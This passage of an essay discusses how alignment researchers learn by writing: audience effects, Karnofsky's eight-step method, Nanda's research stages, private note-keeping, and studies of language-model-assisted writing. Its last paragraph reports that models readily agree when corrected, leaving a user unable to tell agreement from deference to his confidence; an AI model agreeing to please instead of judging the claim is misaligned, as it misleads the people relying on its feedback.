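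MIRI's researchers still had each other as an audience in those rooms. They knew many of their colleagues' views and presumably trusted their judgment. These are the conditions under which Tetlock's participants conformed and the Cologne students' memories shifted. So the policy may have relieved the fear of outsiders but not the pressure to agree with colleagues. A personal note avoids both, as long as the writer isn't preparing to show it to those colleagues.

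### Readers on a forum

None of these experiments involved researchers' notes. Most of the participants were students who wrote for a few minutes about politics or a stranger's character, whereas an alignment researcher may think about one problem for a year. Applying the results to forum posts is an extrapolation, and the direction of an effect is more likely to carry over than its size.

A regular contributor to LessWrong knows roughly what readers think about some broad questions, such as how hard alignment is, but usually can't guess what commenters will say about a narrower one, such as whether the bits of selection in the lie detector example add up. Based on Tetlock's results, we would expect some conformity on the first kind of question and more self-criticism on the second. Dai fills gaps in his knowledge so as not to look stupid, which fits the second case. Researchers who agree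 with most readers may benefit least from an audience, because among participants who expected a liberal listener, the more liberal ones wrote less complex thoughts.

People who write a private note they don't expect to defend lose both the pressure to conform and the useful pressure to criticise their own thinking. In Tetlock's experiment, people with nobody to answer to didn't criticise themselves much. The researcher in the invented example did so without an audience, but plenty of people would have stopped at the number of bits.

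The order also matters. The experiment suggests that if the same researcher had first posted a confident claim that choosing between checkpoints ruins lie detectors, and a commenter had then questioned whether the choices were independent, the researcher would have looked for reasons why the choices were independent. A researcher who wants early feedback can reduce this risk by posting the question before taking a side.

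## How do you learn by writing, and when should readers come in?

In *Learning By Writing* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explains how he forms detailed opinions on many subjects. He recommends taking a side before you know much about the question, then attacking that position. He reads only to help him write, and nobody else needs to see a draft until the last of his eight steps.

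### Karnofsky's eight steps

His example is the claim that human history is a story of life getting gradually and consistently better.

1. Pick a claim that would be important if true, and might be true.
2. Read a little. Karnofsky read the relevant parts of two books by Steven Pinker, *The Better Angels of Our Nature* and *Enlightenment Now*, then looked for critics, who mostly argued that hunter-gatherers were peaceful.
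3. Write down a hypothesis and defend it aggressively, long before you are qualified to have one. Karnofsky wrote that life had improved throughout history. The good data covered only the last few hundred years, but hunter-gatherers had been very violent, so the earliest times probably fitted the same trend.
4. List the weaknesses. His charts all came from books that might be biased, he had only skimmed the critics, and violent hunter-gatherers might still have lived well in other ways.
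5. Choose the subquestion most likely to change the claim, and read about that.
6. Revise the claim or switch sides. Karnofsky tried arguing that hunter-gatherers had got gender relations and mental health right, that agriculture had ruined this, and that humanity had been climbing out of the hole ever since.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 many times.
8. Show a draft to people you know, then to experts and the public.

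He now thinks the first claim and its reversal are both wrong, and he has reached two narrower conclusions. Gender relations before agriculture seem to have been bad, though the evidence is far from conclusive and comparing them with today's is especially hard. Hunter-gatherers were violent, but violence probably got worse after agriculture began and fell only later, though he can't say exactly when.

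Karnofsky objects to reading both sides before writing anything, because "has life got better?" splits into a separate question for every measure and every period, and anyone who wanted to understand all of them would never finish reading. Once he had written that a huge number of charts show recent improvement, he could see that checking any one of them wouldn't change much; the weak part of the claim was about the distant past.

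Matuschak worries that an angle chosen in advance tends to determine the conclusion, and Karnofsky chooses his angle on very little evidence. Karnofsky guards against this by arguing the other side even when nothing has convinced him of it, which he finds gets him further than trying to be even-handed from the start. The researcher in the invented lie detector example could do the same, first drafting the argument that repeatedly choosing between checkpoints ruins a detector, then making the best case that it does little harm because the checkpoints are so alike. The second draft would lead the researcher to the question the idea depends on, which is how much the checkpoints differ.

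### Supplying the criticism yourself

In steps 3 and 4, Karnofsky looks for the weaknesses in his own work that commenters would otherwise find. He says step 8 works in basically the same way, except that other people notice many of the weaknesses. He publishes when he can't easily find more problems and wants to know whether anyone else can. He talks to people much earlier, but he picks ones who know more than he does and with whom little is at stake. So the early steps can include conversations, but they don't have readers.

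A claim is also easier to abandon if nobody has seen it. In Tetlock's experiment, committing to a view first made people's thinking simpler only when they expected a listener. Karnofsky commits to a view more boldly than those participants did and then reverses it completely, which would be awkward if he had already posted the first version and was answering comments on it.

The method requires the writer to find the faults, and Karnofsky admits that people with more background knowledge and more practice are much better at this. A newcomer to alignment may list every objection they can think of and still miss the one a specialist would raise first. Newcomers should probably get feedback on a draft (step 8) sooner, at least from one knowledgeable person.

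Karnofsky acknowledges that this process is unpleasant. After reading, he constantly feels that he knows what he thinks, but as soon as he starts writing, he notices that he doesn't. Any subquestion could take up a lifetime, and after a massive deep dive he often realises that most of it was unnecessary. About half the time he ends up agreeing with the conventional wisdom, and the people he tells say they had assumed as much. He also can't predict well when a project will be done, which is a serious problem for a researcher whose grant has a fixed end date. He believes he retains more this way than by reading, but he bases this on his impression of his own memory, not on a comparison.

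### Writing up experiments

Karnofsky could investigate hunter-gatherers by reading what other people had found, but alignment researchers often have to produce the evidence themselves. Nanda's *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), which draws on supervising more than 20 papers, describes the stages of that work. After choosing a problem, a researcher explores it by running many quick experiments just to gain information. The researcher then tests specific hypotheses until convinced of an answer. The last stage is distillation, which means writing up the findings for others.

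Nanda doesn't ask people to have a hypothesis from the start. He thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they are still exploring but feel bad that they don't have a clear hypothesis yet. At this stage, he advises keeping a highlights document of the most interesting results so far, because it makes connections easier to spot. His advice differs from Karnofsky's because Karnofsky looks for claims that somebody is already making. A researcher who wonders what changes inside a language model when developers train it to chat has no claim to challenge yet, so a list of odd results is more useful than a bold first draft.

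Nanda's account comes closest to Karnofsky's when he discusses the write-up. Nanda says that writing forces you to clarify your own understanding, and that you often notice holes and missing experiments as you do it. People commonly report that they didn't really understand their project until they wrote it up. The standard is also higher than when you were convincing yourself, because readers are more sceptical and haven't seen everything you have.

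Nanda has seen people start thinking about publication too late and too early. Some regard the write-up as time taken away from research and leave it to the last minute, when it's too late to run an experiment they notice is missing as they draft. He usually tells the researchers he trains to start writing a month before a conference deadline. Others aim for conference acceptance from the beginning. They may then choose questions that look good over questions that matter, or look for the kind of evidence reviewers like instead of establishing what is true.

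Together, the two warnings suggest that a researcher should start thinking about readers after choosing the question and reaching a tentative answer, but while there is still time for more experiments. Nanda recommends going back a stage or two if the draft shows that things are messier than they seemed.

A draft written for others may help its writer even if nobody reads it. The LessWrong comment *How do you manage your pipeline beyond collecting ideas?* separates capturing an idea, developing it by explaining it to yourself, and communicating it to others. The commenter finds that communicating an idea adds much more detail and often uncovers new problems, "even if no one reads the writeup". A researcher could therefore write for outsiders, learn from it, and publish nothing, although Nanda points out that unpublished research rarely has any impact.

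Gwern's rule is to write something up once you have explained it three times. By then you know that it keeps coming up, and you have several rough drafts to work from.

### How good should a private note be?

Johannes Mayer, who works on alignment, argues in *All of Johannes C. Mayer's Comments + Replies* that researchers need a log of their own work. He often forgets why something seemed worth doing. He gets sidetracked, decides the work isn't much good, and drops it all for something completely different. Later he realises that the original reason was sound and that he should have gone back only a step or two. A log helps only if he can understand it when he comes back.

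In a LessWrong discussion of why some people develop ideas and others only read them, Mayer said he now aims for the same quality in his private notes as in public writing. He used to write so many disconnected bullet points that his notes were hard to understand and no fun to read, so he rarely reread them. Now he writes full sentences. He recommends thinking of your future self as part of the audience, and says the habit is good practice for publishing.

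Abram Demski, the alignment researcher who had started the discussion, was less keen. He too had written a huge amount in private idea journals, then moved to mailing lists before writing publicly. He agreed that notes should be useful to your future self, but thought that writing his own to the standard of a public essay would make capturing each idea take too long. He also doubted that you can get the benefit of an audience by imagining one. In his experience, "something magic happens" when there are real people he wants to explain something to. They don't have to be the public, though a friend who already understands you may not make you clarify an idea as strangers would.

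The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because notes have to last for different lengths of time. Demski's own post *Capturing Ideas* describes four kinds of writing:

- A jot is a few words, and he can still understand it for at least a week.
- A gloss is a summary of about a paragraph, enough to keep the idea alive for weeks or months.
- Development is informal free-writing, in which he proposes solutions and finds out what is wrong with them.
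- Refinement produces a more formal text, often for other people.

Mayer's standard would be unreasonable for a jot, but it makes sense for a gloss that must still be useful in the spring. Matuschak's evergreen notes need to be even better, because he means to keep them for years.

Demski argues for having several stages, each with a higher standard than the last. Without a gap between thinking and speaking, he says, you would have to censor your conscious thoughts to avoid saying bad things, and fewer ideas would occur to you. This supports private writing more directly than anything in Matuschak's rule about audiences. But Demski also warns that collecting ideas becomes less enjoyable if you never do anything with them. One reader of the post had captured ideas for years but stopped when he found he was having hundreds a day and using hardly any. He reckoned that an idea worth pursuing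 would come back.

Mayer estimates that he had written more than a million words of ideas before he published anything. Later, he got very negative feedback on an article he had worked on for over a week, and he basically stopped writing about that topic for six months. It took him months to suspect that the feedback was the reason. Even so, he thinks earlier conversations would have helped, because he had become so bad at explaining his ideas that people kept criticising something other than what he meant. He would rather have learned to detach himself from his ideas than isolate himself as much as he did.

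### Does writing help people learn?

The evidence so far consists of people describing habits that suit them. Education researchers have tested a simpler question, whether pupils learn more about a subject when they write about it. *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) combined 56 experiments with pupils in Grades 1 to 12 and found that writing improved learning by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical pupil who wrote would do better than about 62% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if writing had no effect.

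The gain was about the same in all three subjects and at every level of schooling. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through Writing* (2023), a short review of the same results, reports a gain of 0.42 for argumentative texts, the kind closest to Karnofsky's. That figure comes from only seven studies, and its margin of error easily includes the 0.34 for informational texts. In *The Writing Effect*, Natalie Wexler describes the general effect of writing on learning as small and warns that the data can be mixed.

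The result should carry over best to the early part of alignment research, when the researcher is learning what others have already established. A pupil writing about photosynthesis is also learning something that a teacher understands and can test. Once the researcher reaches a question that nobody can answer, there is no test to check their understanding, and fluent writing may make a mistake more convincing to its author. Graham and colleagues also left out most studies in which the control group wrote to learn as well, so the 0.30 is mainly the advantage of writing over not writing. Nearly all researchers already write something and want to know whether to write it for themselves or for readers, but the average doesn't compare those two options.

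### Letting a language model write the post

Much of the work of turning notes into a post is writing the prose, which language models can now do in minutes. Nanda credits Gemini 2.5 Pro as his co-author on the post about research stages. He gave it a long voice memo and 200,000 tokens (very roughly 150,000 words) of his earlier blog posts. Gwern used a model to help expand a comment about the novel *Dune* into a short essay in perhaps an hour. He says that a model like Claude Opus 4.6 can write a decent essay from a prompt with two sentences of content, so the bottleneck is increasingly having a good idea.

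Nanda had formed his views over many projects and talked them through aloud before the model wrote anything. A model given only a two-sentence prompt has to find most of the argument too. *Procedural Collapse* (2026) offers a way to distinguish these cases. A writer loses no understanding by delegating typo fixes, citation formatting or a transition whose meaning is already settled. But writing is useful to the writer because of the work of stating an argument and discovering halfway through that you don't yet know what you think. Karnofsky constantly makes that discovery. If he began by asking a model for the essay, he might get a fluent version of a view he didn't hold.

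Experiments with students give this some support:

- *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 117 people wrote with ChatGPT, a human expert, a checklist or no help. The ChatGPT group wrote the best essays but showed no matching gain in knowledge.
- In a separate study by Kosmyna and colleagues, 83% of the people who used a language model could not recall a sentence from the essay they had just produced.
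- Barcaui (2025) gave some undergraduates unrestricted access to ChatGPT while they studied. They scored lower on a test 45 days later than students who had used traditional methods.

The order of work may matter as well. Kosmyna and colleagues brought back 18 participants and found that those who had written unaided before using a model had better recall than those who had started with one. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) weighs this result and Barcaui's, and concludes that they don't justify a general claim that models impair thinking. Eighteen people are too few to base a research practice on. The participants were also working on assigned tasks, whereas a researcher who has spent three months on an experiment will remember it whoever writes the paragraphs. But that researcher could miss a hole in their reasoning that drafting would have exposed, and none of these studies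 measured that.

Writers may not notice what they lose by relying on a model. In a user study reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on a model found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote without a model. Those who used a model only for information or advice rated their essays about the same as people who wrote without one.

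Limiting the model's help might be enough. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) assigned 24 students to write with no model, with unlimited access, or with at most three prompts and answers of up to 100 words. The essays were equally good. Of the students with limited access, 62.5% would have submitted theirs as independent work, compared with 25% of those with unlimited access. Each group had only eight students, so this is a difference of five against two and could easily be chance. The students with unlimited access also spent more time writing, so delegating doesn't always save time.

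A researcher can also ask a model to criticise a draft rather than write one, which would make the model a kind of reader for Karnofsky's fourth step. Mayer has models explain technical concepts to him and tells them how he understands those concepts. They quite often catch his mistakes, but they also quite often make their own, and when he corrects them and is right, they usually agree at once. That is reassuring on a well-known topic, where he can look up the answer, but on an open alignment question he couldn't easily tell whether a model agreed because he was right or because he sounded sure.
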